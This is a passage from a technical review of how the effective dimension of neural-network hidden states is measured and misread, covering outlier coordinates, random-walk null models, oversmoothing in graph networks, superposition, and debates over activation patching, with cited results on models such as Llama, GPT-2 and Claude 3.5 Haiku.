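A single coordinate can distort the result in the same way as a single token. Suppose that the states have 101 uncorrelated coordinates, one with a variance of 1,000 and the others with a variance of 1 each. The effective dimension is

$$\frac{(1{,}000 + 100)^2}{1{,}000^2 + 100} \approx 1.21$$

Without the large coordinate, it is 100. The entropy-based effective rank barely improves matters, at 2.06 with the large coordinate included.

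Such "rogue dimensions" are common in language models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, computed participation ratios before and after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.

| Model | Largest coordinate's share of variance | Effective dimension | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 |
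| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 94 |

OLMo appears to have nearly 30 times as many dimensions as Llama before standardisation, but almost the same number afterwards. Neither column gives the single correct dimension, but a conclusion that depends on whether the data are standardised is mainly about the outliers.

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the low values to one coordinate in each model, but the percentages don't fit that explanation. The effective dimension rounds to 1.0 only if the first principal component accounts for at least 95% of the variance, and Qwen's largest coordinate accounts for only 59%. If both figures describe the same states, other large coordinates must vary with that one. Removing only the largest would then leave much of the distortion.

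The treatment of outliers also partly explains why published figures for similar models differ so much. Wang and colleagues excluded vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, which should remove most massive activations, and found that the states used almost the whole space. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues kept the first token and found that one direction dominated.

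Some low values are not caused by outliers. Reblitz-Richardson also measured states at the control token just before a chat model starts its reply, where the model's decision to refuse a request can be read from its state. The effective dimension at this token was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models. In OLMo, the largest coordinate held 0.2% of the variance at this token, and standardising raised the effective dimension only from 14.7 to 20.3. At the last token of the request, the effective dimension was 42 to 97 in the three models with data.

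For most of the models, these estimates come from 240 texts. By the approximation of Chun and colleagues, a measured value of 97 would then correspond to a true value of about 160, while a value of 10 would hardly change. The real gap between the two positions is therefore probably wider than the measured one. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the control token as a narrow channel for the decision. A less specific explanation is that the token is identical in every prompt, so its state can vary only through what attention brings from earlier positions.

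### Counting characters along a curve

In one case, researchers have connected a low-dimensional curve in a language model to a specific calculation. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, and language models learn to break lines in the right places even though they receive tokens rather than letters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Anthropic, which makes the model, first published the study in October 2025.

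The model has to count the characters on the current line, compare that number with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the states after an early layer over all tokens with the same character count, which gave one vector for each count from 1 to 150.

The 150 averages lie in order along a twisting curve. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, because the count is enough to locate a point on it. Six principal components account for 95% of the variance. Although the curve twists, a linear fit could predict the count from the states with an R² of 0.985, so an excellent linear fit doesn't show that a representation is straight.

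The six dimensions describe the average state for each count. The full states have far more dimensions, because tokens with the same count still differ in meaning, grammar and much else, and averaging removes most of those differences. If we group the states by count, the variation among the averages is the between-group part *B* of the covariance, and all other variation is in the within-group part *W*.

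A curve suits this task better than a straight line. If 150 counts were spaced along a line far enough apart to distinguish, some vectors would have to be much longer than others. A curve can separate neighbouring counts while keeping the vectors at similar lengths.

Bending also makes it possible to compare the count with the line width. Attention heads compare vectors through inner products. If the count and the width were each a single positive number, their product would simply grow as either one grew, with no peak where they matched. Suppose instead that they are points on a circle at angles θ and φ. Their inner product is cos(φ − θ), which is largest when the angles are equal. If the head first rotates one of the points by an angle δ, the inner product becomes

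$$\cos(\varphi - \theta - \delta)$$

and is largest when the count is a fixed distance short of the width. The model's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work in this way. Before a head's transformation, the best-matched vectors for count and width had a cosine of only about 0.25. Afterwards the cosine was close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. Several heads use different offsets, so that together they can estimate how many characters remain.

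Two experiments tested whether the model uses the curve. In one, Gurnee and colleagues set the leading components of the count averages to zero at a single early layer. This had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same size.

The other experiment changed the count instead of removing it. In a text with lines of up to 50 characters, the current line had reached 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. At the last two tokens, in three neighbouring layers, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the one for a different count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is more specific evidence than the ablation because the output changed as expected for a different count, but it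 comes from a single prompt.

The curve also shows how messages can gain dimensions when they are added together. In the first layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, each of the important heads writes its output along a nearly straight line, but the outputs add up to a curve. For instance, two heads could produce a circle if one contributed cos θ along one axis and the other sin θ along a perpendicular axis. Five heads in this layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and using 11 heads across the first two layers raised it to 0.97. In Li and colleagues' graph network, by contrast, the sum of many messages stayed close to a single path.

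Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, used a similar curve to train another model, Llama-3.1-8B. They adjusted the model to move its count averages towards an ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. This reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct outputs.

Todd and colleagues also trained the model on questions such as which month is four months after June, again by adjusting only the geometry of its states. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. When they copied just the adjusted coordinates into the original model, accuracy reached only 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain, so the improvement did not come from the curve alone. The training had also changed parts of the state that it did not target.

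## Low dimension that learning did not produce

The low dimensions in the previous sections came from trained networks, but some of them might have appeared without any training. States that change gradually trace a low-dimensional path even when every change is random. Message passing makes the states of different nodes more alike even before training, and simple inputs produce little variation in the states. A small sample can also lower the measured dimension. We can detect each cause by measuring a control, a system that has the suspected cause but not the learning.

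### A random walk looks low-dimensional

A random walk is a path in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that most of the variance of a random walk in a high-dimensional space lies along just a few dimensions. This is true of a walk of 1,000 steps even though, in a space with far more than 1,000 dimensions, almost every step points in a new direction.

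In such a space, two random steps are almost perpendicular and have about the same length, which we can set to 1. The inner product of the positions at times *s* and *t* is then close to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of *s* and *t*. The table of these inner products, once centred, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a constant factor. Its eigenvectors are cosines that complete *k* half-cycles over the *n* steps of the walk, and the eigenvalues are

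$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left(1 - \cos(\pi k/n)\right)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}$$

Slow movements therefore hold most of the variance. The sum of 1/*k*² over all *k* is π²/6, so in a long walk the *k*th component has the share

$$p_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first component has 61% of the variance, and the first three together have 83%. The sum of 1/*k*⁴ is π⁴/90, which makes the effective dimension

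$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2} = \frac{\pi^4}{36}\cdot\frac{90}{\pi^4} = 2.5$$

The result is exact in the limit of a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps. It holds for any zero-mean distribution of steps, as long as the steps vary in many more directions than there are steps. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions had almost exactly these variances.

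A plot of the walk can also be misleading. The position follows a cosine with one half-cycle along the first principal component and a cosine with two half-cycles along the second. Since cos 2*x* = 2cos²*x* − 1, the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, and the plot shows a smooth parabola. This looks like a manifold, although the walk's only structure is that each step starts from the previous position.

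Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived this because researchers were plotting the parameters of networks during training in the same way. They recorded the parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier, over 1,500 consecutive steps at the start, middle and end of training. The spectrum generally resembled that of a random walk, except that the first component was larger, as it would be if the parameters also drifted steadily in one direction. The derivation applies to any sequence of vectors, so it covers hidden states as well as parameters.

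For a single trajectory, 83% is therefore a fairer baseline for three components than the 2.3% that Mirjanić and colleagues used for their shortest-path network. But they combined many trajectories, which changes the baseline again.

### The null model has to match the data

The participation ratios that Li, Tolias and Pitkow found, 1.74 for states and 3.37 for messages, can't fairly be compared with 2.5, because their vectors have only 12 numbers and they pooled thousands of runs. The participation ratio depends strongly on the width of the space, the length of the run and the number of runs.

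For one long walk with equal variance in each of *d* directions, dividing the average numerator of the participation ratio by its average denominator gives

$$\mathrm{PR} \approx \frac{d + 0.8}{0.4d + 1.4}$$

This is 1 for one dimension and about 2.1 for 12. The same method gives the other approximate values in this table.

| Simulated path | Effective dimension |
|---|---|
| One long walk, very many dimensions | 2.5 |
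| One long walk, 12 dimensions | 2.1 |
| One walk with a pull towards the origin, 100 steps, 12 dimensions | 5.7 |
| The same, 1,000 steps | 10.7 |
| 1,000 long walks from the same start, 12 dimensions | 11.9 |

At every step, the two walks with a pull lose a tenth of their distance from the origin and then take a random step. They are often more realistic than a free walk, because hidden states can't move away from the origin forever. At first such a walk spreads out like a free one. Within about ten steps, though, the pull removes most of the influence of the starting point, and the walk keeps moving in new directions after that. Its dimension therefore grows with the length of the run until it reaches the width of the space. The limit that Gao and colleagues derived for brain activity grows with time in the same way.

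Pooling the walks has the largest effect. Each walk varies mostly along a few directions, but these differ between walks, so a thousand pooled walks fill all 12 dimensions almost evenly. If the steps are larger in some directions than in others, the pooled covariance matrix is proportional to that of the steps, so both have the same effective dimension, and smoothness in time does not affect the pooled value.

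Smoothness is therefore unlikely to explain Li and colleagues' pooled figures. It is a more serious concern for the path of a single node in a single run, where we'd expect a smooth curve from almost any gradual process. The measured 1.74 is far below the null's 11.9, but this difference means little because a network's weights favour some directions even before training. A useful simulation needs the same width, number of runs, run length and step sizes as the data.

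### Real paths against random ones

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) ran a matched comparison of this kind in *Progressive Cramming*. They searched for a single input vector that would make a language model reproduce a given text word for word, without changing the model. They started with the first token and added one token at a time, beginning each search at the previous solution. The successive solutions form a path through a space of up to 4,096 dimensions.

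For each path, they counted the components needed to explain 99% of the variance. They then did the same for a random walk with the same jump lengths in shuffled order, but with each jump in a random direction. The table gives averages over about 50 texts.

| Model | Points on the path | Components, real path | Components, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 38 | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 53 | 15.3 | 18.3 |
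| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 82.8 | 51.3 |

In the three smaller models, the path needed only 11% to 18% fewer components than the random walk. A count of 13 in a space of hundreds of dimensions looks like a discovery, but most of the reduction comes from adding up jumps. In Llama, with 8 billion parameters, the path had more dimensions than the random walk. We'd still call 83 out of 4,096 low, but no explanation based on smoothness alone predicts an excess. (The 1/*k*² rule would have predicted about 60 components for Llama rather than 51, which is another reason to simulate the null instead of using the formula.)

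Because these counts are not participation ratios, a path could match the random walk on one measure and differ from it on the other.

Tarasov and colleagues also found that, in Llama, large jumps tended to follow large ones and small jumps small ones, with a correlation of 0.44 between the sizes of successive jumps. Shuffling the jumps removed the correlation, and the smallest model had none even without shuffling. The researchers interpret this as a path that stays in one region for a while and then leaps to another, which the number of components alone would not reveal.

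Even a path that differs from its null may be poor evidence about the solutions it passes through. Repeating the search from the same starting vector with different learning rates produced solutions that reproduced the text equally well but were typically 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from one another as from the start. Their directions from the start were nearly perpendicular, with average cosines between 0.04 and 0.24. Good solutions are therefore spread over many dimensions, and each path covers only a small part of them. In Llama, the dimension count reflected how the search moved more than what it found. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 1 increased the count from about 41 to 187, while the number of tokens stored stayed near 1,290.

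Hidden states raise the same problem. If we run a recurrent network from a single starting state on similar inputs, we measure only the dimension of the states it visited. It might use many more dimensions with other starting states and inputs.

### What message passing does before training

Message passing can make the states of nodes more alike without any learning, and this effect doesn't depend on time. Suppose each node on the chain 1–2–3 replaces its state with the average of its own state and its neighbours' states. States of 0, 2 and 6 become 1, 2.67 and 4 after one round, and 1.83, 2.56 and 3.33 after two. The difference between the two ends halves in every round, from 6 to 3 to 1.5.

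If the states are vectors, each round of message passing weakens some patterns of difference between nodes more than others, so the variance becomes less even and the dimension falls. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* measured this in untrained networks. The graph represented 57,903 scientific articles, with separate nodes for their claims, methods, results and evidence. Without message passing, the effective rank of the states ranged from 42 to 59 across node types. With three layers of message passing and random weights, it ranged from 10 to 29. These are entropy-based ranks, so the participation ratios would be lower.

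The study also trained such networks to predict the representation of a hidden part of an article from the visible parts. After training, the effective rank was 54.9 without message passing and 18.0 with three layers of it. The architecture is enough to explain the 18.0, which is well within the range for untrained networks. Without that comparison, a reader could mistake the lower rank for evidence that the network had learned to compress the graph.

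A rank of 18 also did not mean that the states were useful. The trained network was no better than chance at identifying the hidden part among candidates from all the articles. The inputs contained enough information to do this, since averaging the input features of the visible parts put the correct answer first 96% of the time. Differences between articles accounted for 86% of the variance in the inputs but only 0.4% in the trained states, where nearly all the remaining variance separated claims from methods and results. The comparison covers only the inputs and the final states, so it does not show whether training caused this shift or the random weights had already done so.

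All of these results come from one collection of articles, and the trained networks did not match the published scores of the method they were based on. On a standard set of molecules, for example, their accuracy was 0.686, compared with the published 0.874. This weakens general conclusions about the method, but the ranks before training don't depend on how well training worked.

### When low dimension means lost information

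If averaging continues for enough layers, all the nodes end up with nearly the same state, and the network can no longer distinguish them. This is called oversmoothing. Zhang, Higham and colleagues proved in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025) that a measure of dimension falls to 1 in many deep graph networks.

The simplest case is a linear network. Let each row of *X* be the state of one node. A layer computes

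$$X^{(l+1)} = A X^{(l)} W^{(l)}$$

where *A* mixes the states of neighbouring nodes and *W* mixes the units within each state. One pattern of activity across the nodes, the leading eigenvector of *A*, grows fastest or shrinks slowest. Every other pattern weakens relative to it by a factor of at least |λ₂/λ₁| per layer in the long run, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of *A*. The weights can't reverse this by making the states larger, because they enlarge the leading pattern too.

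Zhang and colleagues use the numerical rank, which is the total of the squared singular values divided by the largest. Splitting *X* into the leading pattern $X_\parallel$ and the remainder $X_\perp$ gives

$$\text{numerical rank} \le 1 + \frac{\|X_\perp\|^2}{\|X_\parallel\|^2}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. As the remainder becomes negligible, the limit approaches 1. For linear networks, the proof assumes that λ₁ is strictly larger than λ₂ and that the weights are random, under mild conditions. A second proof covers some nonlinear networks whose weights are never negative. Networks outside these conditions may avoid the collapse.

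The numerical rank here uses uncentred states. If every node has exactly the same state, this rank is 1, but the centred variance is zero and the participation ratio is 0/0. In practice, small differences between nodes remain. On the chain, one end is soon high and the other low, because that pattern halves in each round while the only other pattern shrinks sixfold. The participation ratio then also approaches 1, but it describes a difference that has almost vanished. Reporting the total variance with the dimension would show how small that difference is.

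Zhang and colleagues tested whether accuracy varies with rank by training neural networks with 2 to 24 layers to classify nodes in seven data sets, including citation networks. They calculated the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the amount by which the rank exceeded 1.

| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entropy-based effective rank | 0.91 |
| Numerical rank | 0.84 |
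| Squared differences between neighbours (Dirichlet energy) | −0.72 |

The last measure is commonly used to measure oversmoothing, and it should also fall as the nodes become alike. It usually had the opposite relation to accuracy, which can happen because it grows whenever the states become larger overall. The participation ratio ignores scale, so it doesn't have this weakness.

The correlations don't show that the loss of rank caused the loss of accuracy, because the networks differed in depth, and deep networks are also harder to train for other reasons. But the results do show that a lower rank doesn't always mean a network has found a simpler solution. On the citation network Cora, the 24-layer networks had a much lower rank than the 2-layer ones and about a quarter of their accuracy.

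Li and colleagues' belief-propagation network does not suffer the same collapse, although its roughly 100 steps of message passing could in principle cause it. The network accounts for 98.8% of the variance in targets that differ from node to node, which would be impossible if the nodes had nearly identical states. Each node also receives its own input at every step, which renews the differences between them.

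### What the inputs and the task already fix

A network that receives low-dimensional data will tend to have low-dimensional states, and most natural data have fewer dimensions than their format suggests. According to *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (Mézard, 2023), images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection have 784 pixels but an intrinsic dimension of about 15. Images of the digit 1 alone have about 7 dimensions, and images of the digit 8 about 13. The paper also gives an intrinsic dimension of about 35 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which lie in a space of 1,024 dimensions.

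These estimates come from the distance between nearest neighbours, which shrinks in proportion to $P^{-1/D}$ as the number of images *P* grows. With *D* = 15, halving the distance takes 2¹⁵ (32,768) times as many images. If the images filled all 784 dimensions, no realistic collection would bring neighbours noticeably closer.

The variances of natural data are also uneven. Mézard notes that the large eigenvalues typically follow a power law. If 1,000 components had variances proportional to 1/*k*, the effective dimension would be 34. With variances proportional to 1/*k*², it would be about 2.5, even if the data had no order in time. A random walk has the same effective dimension, so a value of 2.5 does not prove that a path is random.

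A layer with random weights can bend and stretch its input data, but it can't add independent variables. If the inputs depend on 15 variables, so do the states. The states' effective dimension can still be higher or lower than that of the inputs.

In Li and colleagues' task, each node receives one number at a time and has to output one number. We can estimate what an untrained network would do with such an input by treating its update as linear, which is often reasonable while the weights are small:

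$$s^{t+1} = W s^t + w\,x^t$$

Here *W* is a random matrix and *w* a random vector. If the input *x* changes slowly, as the evidence in this task mostly does, and the network is stable, the state settles close to

$$s^t \approx (I - W)^{-1} w\,x^t$$

The vector that multiplies $x^t$ never changes, so the states lie near a straight line whatever the random weights are. An untrained network could easily have states with an effective dimension between 1 and 2, so 1.74 is not evidence of learning without the untrained value for comparison.

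Under the same approximation, each message would be a weighted sum of the states at the two ends of its edge, and those states lie near a line. If the structural parameters start near zero, all the edges use the same two directions, one for the sender's input and one for the receiver's, so the pooled messages would have an effective dimension of at most about 2. The trained messages have an effective dimension of 3.37, so training may have raised it by giving different edges different paths. If so, the interesting fact about the messages is that their dimension, though far below 12, is higher than an untrained network would produce.

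The task also limits the dimension. Gao and colleagues' upper bound is a product with one factor for each variable in the task. For a single node whose states have settled, the only variable is the evidence. If each unit's activity simply rises or falls once across the range of the evidence, the bound is about one or two dimensions. A value of 1.74 would then be close to the maximum, so it would not be surprisingly low.

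The bound is much weaker for the whole graph, where the evidence at every node varies. With 12 nodes and a factor of only 2 for each, the bound is 2¹², or 4,096, so it can't explain why the states use few of their 12 dimensions. The network's required output is a better explanation, because a node's own evidence accounts for about 92.3% of the variance in its target. If a state held that part along one direction and the remaining 7.7% along another, in proportion to their variances, its effective dimension would be 1.17.

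### Controls to report with the dimension

Four measurements would let readers judge how much of a low dimension needs an explanation in terms of learning.

| Control | How to obtain it | What a similar value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Run the same design with random weights on the same inputs | The architecture and inputs are enough to produce the dimension |
| Shuffled or simulated trajectories | Keep the width, run length, number of runs and step sizes, and randomise the directions or order of the steps | Gradual change is enough |
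| Input dimension | Apply the same analysis to the inputs, including the recent history that can still affect the state | The states reflect how little the inputs vary |
| Task bound | Count the independent quantities that the inputs supply and the outputs require, and estimate how finely the activity can distinguish their values | Any successful network might have a similar dimension |

An untrained network is the most useful single control, because it combines the effects of architecture, inputs and gradual change. Its dimension will vary with the random weights, so one untrained network isn't enough. Measuring 20 would show whether the trained network's dimension is outside their usual range. All of them need the same centring, scaling and pooling as the trained network.

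Training often makes weights larger, which can change the effective dimension by pushing units into the curved part of their response. Another control, shuffling the entries within each trained weight matrix, can separate this effect from what the network learned, because it keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. If the shuffled network has the same effective dimension as the trained one, the sizes of the weights alone may explain that dimension.

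## Testing whether the network uses the dimensions found

If the states of a trained network have a much lower effective dimension than those of any control, three further claims still need their own tests: that the states encode few variables, that the network computes with the directions found, and that the same description will hold on new inputs. Each claim can be false even when the dimension has been measured correctly.

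| Inference | How it can fail | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The activity has few dimensions | Too few samples, a few outliers, or a control with the same dimension | Correct for sampling, inspect the spectrum and measure the controls |
| The activity encodes few variables | Several variables share a direction, or one has little variance | Try to read known variables from the states |
| The network computes with these directions | Later layers ignore them or depend on others | Change the states along them and compare the output with a prediction |
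| The description holds on new inputs | New inputs need directions that hardly varied before | Repeat the test on inputs of a different kind |

### More features than dimensions

A network with two units can record which of six features is present in its input. It gives each feature its own direction, 60° from the next. When a feature is present, the state is a vector of length 1 in its direction. To detect the feature, a later unit takes the inner product of the state with the feature's direction, subtracts 0.5 and replaces negative results with zero. The detector for the feature that is present gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The two neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.5 with the state, so their detectors give zero, as do the other three. If the features are equally common, the effective dimension of the state is 2.

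Researchers call this superposition, and it works only if the features rarely occur together. If the features at 0° and 120° are both present, their vectors add up to the vector at 60°, so the network detects the feature at 60° instead of the two that are present. Quantities that vary independently all the time can't share directions like this. Superposition is therefore a smaller concern for the belief-propagation network, where every node has evidence at every step, than for a language model, where most topics are absent from most sentences.

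Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, looked for shared directions in trained graph networks. In one task, the graphs contained rings of three to six nodes. The network had to decide whether a graph contained both a triangle and a hexagon, and whether it contained both a square and a pentagon. The only information it received about each node was the node's number of neighbours. For each ring size, Pertl and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell from a node's state whether the node belonged to a ring of that size. The classifier's weights gave the direction of that feature.

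The states had 16 numbers, more than enough for four perpendicular directions. But in networks that averaged over the nodes before the final decision, at least two of the four directions nearly coincided, with an absolute cosine above 0.9, in 44% to 88% of 250 training runs, depending on the network's design. The usual pairs were triangles with squares and pentagons with hexagons. Pertl and colleagues explain that message passing detects rings through walks that return to their starting point, and rings of similar size share many of the short walks.

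In some runs, the network had high accuracy even though the rank of its pooled states was lower than the number of features it had learned, so a low rank can understate the number of variables. The evidence from the ring classifiers is less clear, because a classifier counted as successful if it ranked a random member of a ring above a random non-member at least 60% of the time, and chance is 50%. Two weak classifiers with nearly the same direction may both be detecting membership of any ring rather than a particular one.

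Low dimension also weakens a common test of what the states encode, which measures how much of a direction lies within a subspace associated with a concept. In a space with effective dimension *D*, a random unit direction has a projection of about √(3/*D*) onto a three-dimensional subspace. This is 0.05 for *D* = 1,000 but 0.45 for *D* = 14.7, the value Reblitz-Richardson measured at OLMo's control token. At that token, directions for moral concepts had projections of 0.40 to 0.47 onto a subspace built from other moral concepts, while one in twenty random directions had projections above about 0.56. The test couldn't detect a relationship it should have found, so a low projection at that token would not show that a concept was absent.

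### Perturbing the shortest-path network

We can test whether a network computes with a direction by changing its states along that direction and observing the output. Mirjanić and colleagues did this with their shortest-path network. Its states for each set of reweighted graphs formed a cluster that varied mainly along one direction. This direction differed between clusters, so they collected the main directions of hundreds of clusters at every time step and changed each state along the direction of the nearest cluster. As a control, they used the average of all the directions instead.

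| Change to the states | Accuracy with the nearest cluster's direction | Accuracy with the average direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.58% | 93.58% |
| Noise in random directions | 93.17% | 93.17% |
| Noise along the chosen direction | 88.55% | 90.60% |
| Chosen direction removed | 63.46% | 5.20% |
| Only the chosen direction kept | 71.74% | 26.07% |

Noise along the local direction lowered performance by 5.0 percentage points, while random noise lowered it by only 0.4. This difference alone would be weak evidence because the reported spreads are about 4 to 6 points, but removing the direction lowered performance by 30 points, so the network clearly depends on it. Random noise is a lenient control, though, because in 128 dimensions it mostly disturbs directions along which the states hardly vary. Noise along other high-variance directions would be a stricter comparison.

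Keeping only the local direction gave an accuracy of 71.74%, but this result used more information than one number per state. The analysis chose the direction by comparing the full state with hundreds of clusters, and that choice itself contains information about the graph. All the graphs in a cluster have the same shortest routes, so knowing the nearest cluster provides much of the information needed for the right answer. Keeping only the average direction, which does not depend on the graph, gave an accuracy of 26.07%.

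Mirjanić and colleagues conclude that the local directions run along the manifold of states, not across it. They suggest that the manifold is strongly curved, or divided into patches within which small movements leave the algorithm's decisions unchanged. Either would explain why the average direction is a poor substitute for the local one, but not why removing the average direction does much more damage than removing the local one. Perhaps the average direction is close to a large offset shared by all the states, and removing it produces states unlike any the network encountered in training.

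We also don't know what the local direction encodes. Graphs in a cluster have the same routes but different distances. If the direction encodes those differences, small movements along it should change the predicted distances without changing the routes. We could test this by varying the size of the movement and recording the predicted distances and routes. Like the substitution of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, this would be a more specific test than measuring a loss of accuracy.

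### Variance is a poor guide to importance

A later layer can give a large weight to a direction with little variance. Suppose *a* and *b* are independent units with variances of 100 and 1, and an output equals *a* + 10*b*. The first principal component then accounts for 99% of the variance of the states but only half the variance of the output.

Training can produce this kind of imbalance by itself. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks answered both perfectly on new data, but the easy answer accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When the researchers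 kept only the first two principal components of one network, it still answered the easy question perfectly but was at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components.

The network used the weak directions to produce its answers. For each question, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the predicted states for "yes" and "no", then added or subtracted multiples of it. This reversed the answer to that question without affecting the other, except when they made an extremely large change along the hard question's direction. Reversing the answer to the hard question took a smaller change than reversing the answer to the easy one, as we would expect if the readout gives more weight to the weaker signal.

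The order of learning explains part of the imbalance, since training on the hard question first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it. A nonlinear feature can also be computed in more ways than a linear one, and *Representation biases* (2025) explains that this spreads the nonlinear feature's variance over more dimensions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard question first and counted the variance due to any combination of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

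The bias doesn't always favour easy features. ResNet image classifiers learned colour before shape, but in one experiment they gave shape more of the variance. The small networks slightly favoured the hard feature when trained with one common optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. So we can't correct for the bias simply by giving more weight to complicated features.

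Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested the language model GPT-2 by projecting its middle-layer states onto their main components. Perplexity expresses the model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
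| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Even the last 0.1% of the variance matters a great deal here. Salfati explains this by defining a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by its sensitivity, which is how much a small push in that direction changes the predictions. But Salfati also reports that sensitivity was about equal in all directions, which would make importance proportional to variance, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Massive activations are a more likely explanation. Two components held 90% of the variance, so the leading components may mostly describe one unusual token, in which case the projection would discard most of what distinguishes ordinary words. Repeating the test without the first token would show whether this explanation is correct.

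Variance is still informative when we compare very different directions. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured about 1,000 directions per layer, including principal components, directions for concepts and random directions. The network tended to amplify the higher-variance directions more, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.88. However, a direction that the network amplifies more does not necessarily affect the output more, and with correlations of this size, some low-variance directions could still be important.

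### Can copying part of a state mislead?

Removing a direction may damage a network by producing states that don't normally occur. Activation patching, a less disruptive method, runs the network on two inputs and copies all or part of a state from the first run into the second. If the second run's output changes to match the first input, the copied part seems to contain the relevant information. Distributed alignment search learns which direction to copy by adjusting it until the output changes as desired.

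Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a search can find a direction that the network does not normally use. In their toy network, an input *x* sets three hidden units to (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore equals *x*. Only the third unit transmits it, because the first isn't connected to the output and the second, which they call "dormant", is connected but always zero.

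Now suppose we run the network on the input 1, but copy in the state's component along the diagonal between the first two units from a run on the input 5. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs. Copying along the diagonal adds half of this difference to each of the two units, changing the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5, although neither of the two units contributes to the output in normal use.

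Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. In a sentence where Mary and John go shopping and John gives something to a second person, the model has to predict "Mary", and it does this by tracking which of the two positions the repeated name occupied. The researchers searched for a direction that encoded this position in the residual stream, where earlier work had traced the signal, and in the hidden units of a nearby MLP, which seemed to contribute almost nothing. The table shows how much each intervention reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model favours the wrong name.

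| What they copied | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity can't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that lies in those dimensions, the direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction lost little. They concluded that the MLP direction worked by activating a dormant pathway.

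Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that included developers of the search method, disagreed that this is an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the natural variation of hidden units usually has a disconnected part, so we should expect a faithful direction to have one too. In the toy network, for example, even the direction of the third unit fails the test. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

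That result depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is only about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the output to 5. Rescaling does the same for the misleading diagonal, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and the connected part of any vector points along it. Both directions therefore pass the test with rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading diagonal keeps 40% of its effect and the third unit keeps only 20%, so the toy network can't show whether the test works.

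Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions. Their case is stronger in GPT-2, where the MLP and the residual stream are separate components. Wu and colleagues object that copying the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they see as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the preference for the correct name can halve when its probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters because several components usually contribute to a prediction. Both groups found the position information in the residual stream, where copying the learned direction changed the name in 70% to 75% of cases, but they disagree over whether the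 MLP result is a misleading success or a failure.

The effect of copying the whole state offers a useful reference, because it involves no search. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show how the effect of one direction is related to it. Let Δ be the difference between the two states and *w* the gradient, which gives the response of the output to a small change in each unit. Copying along a direction *d* of length 1 changes the output by approximately

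$$(d \cdot w)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

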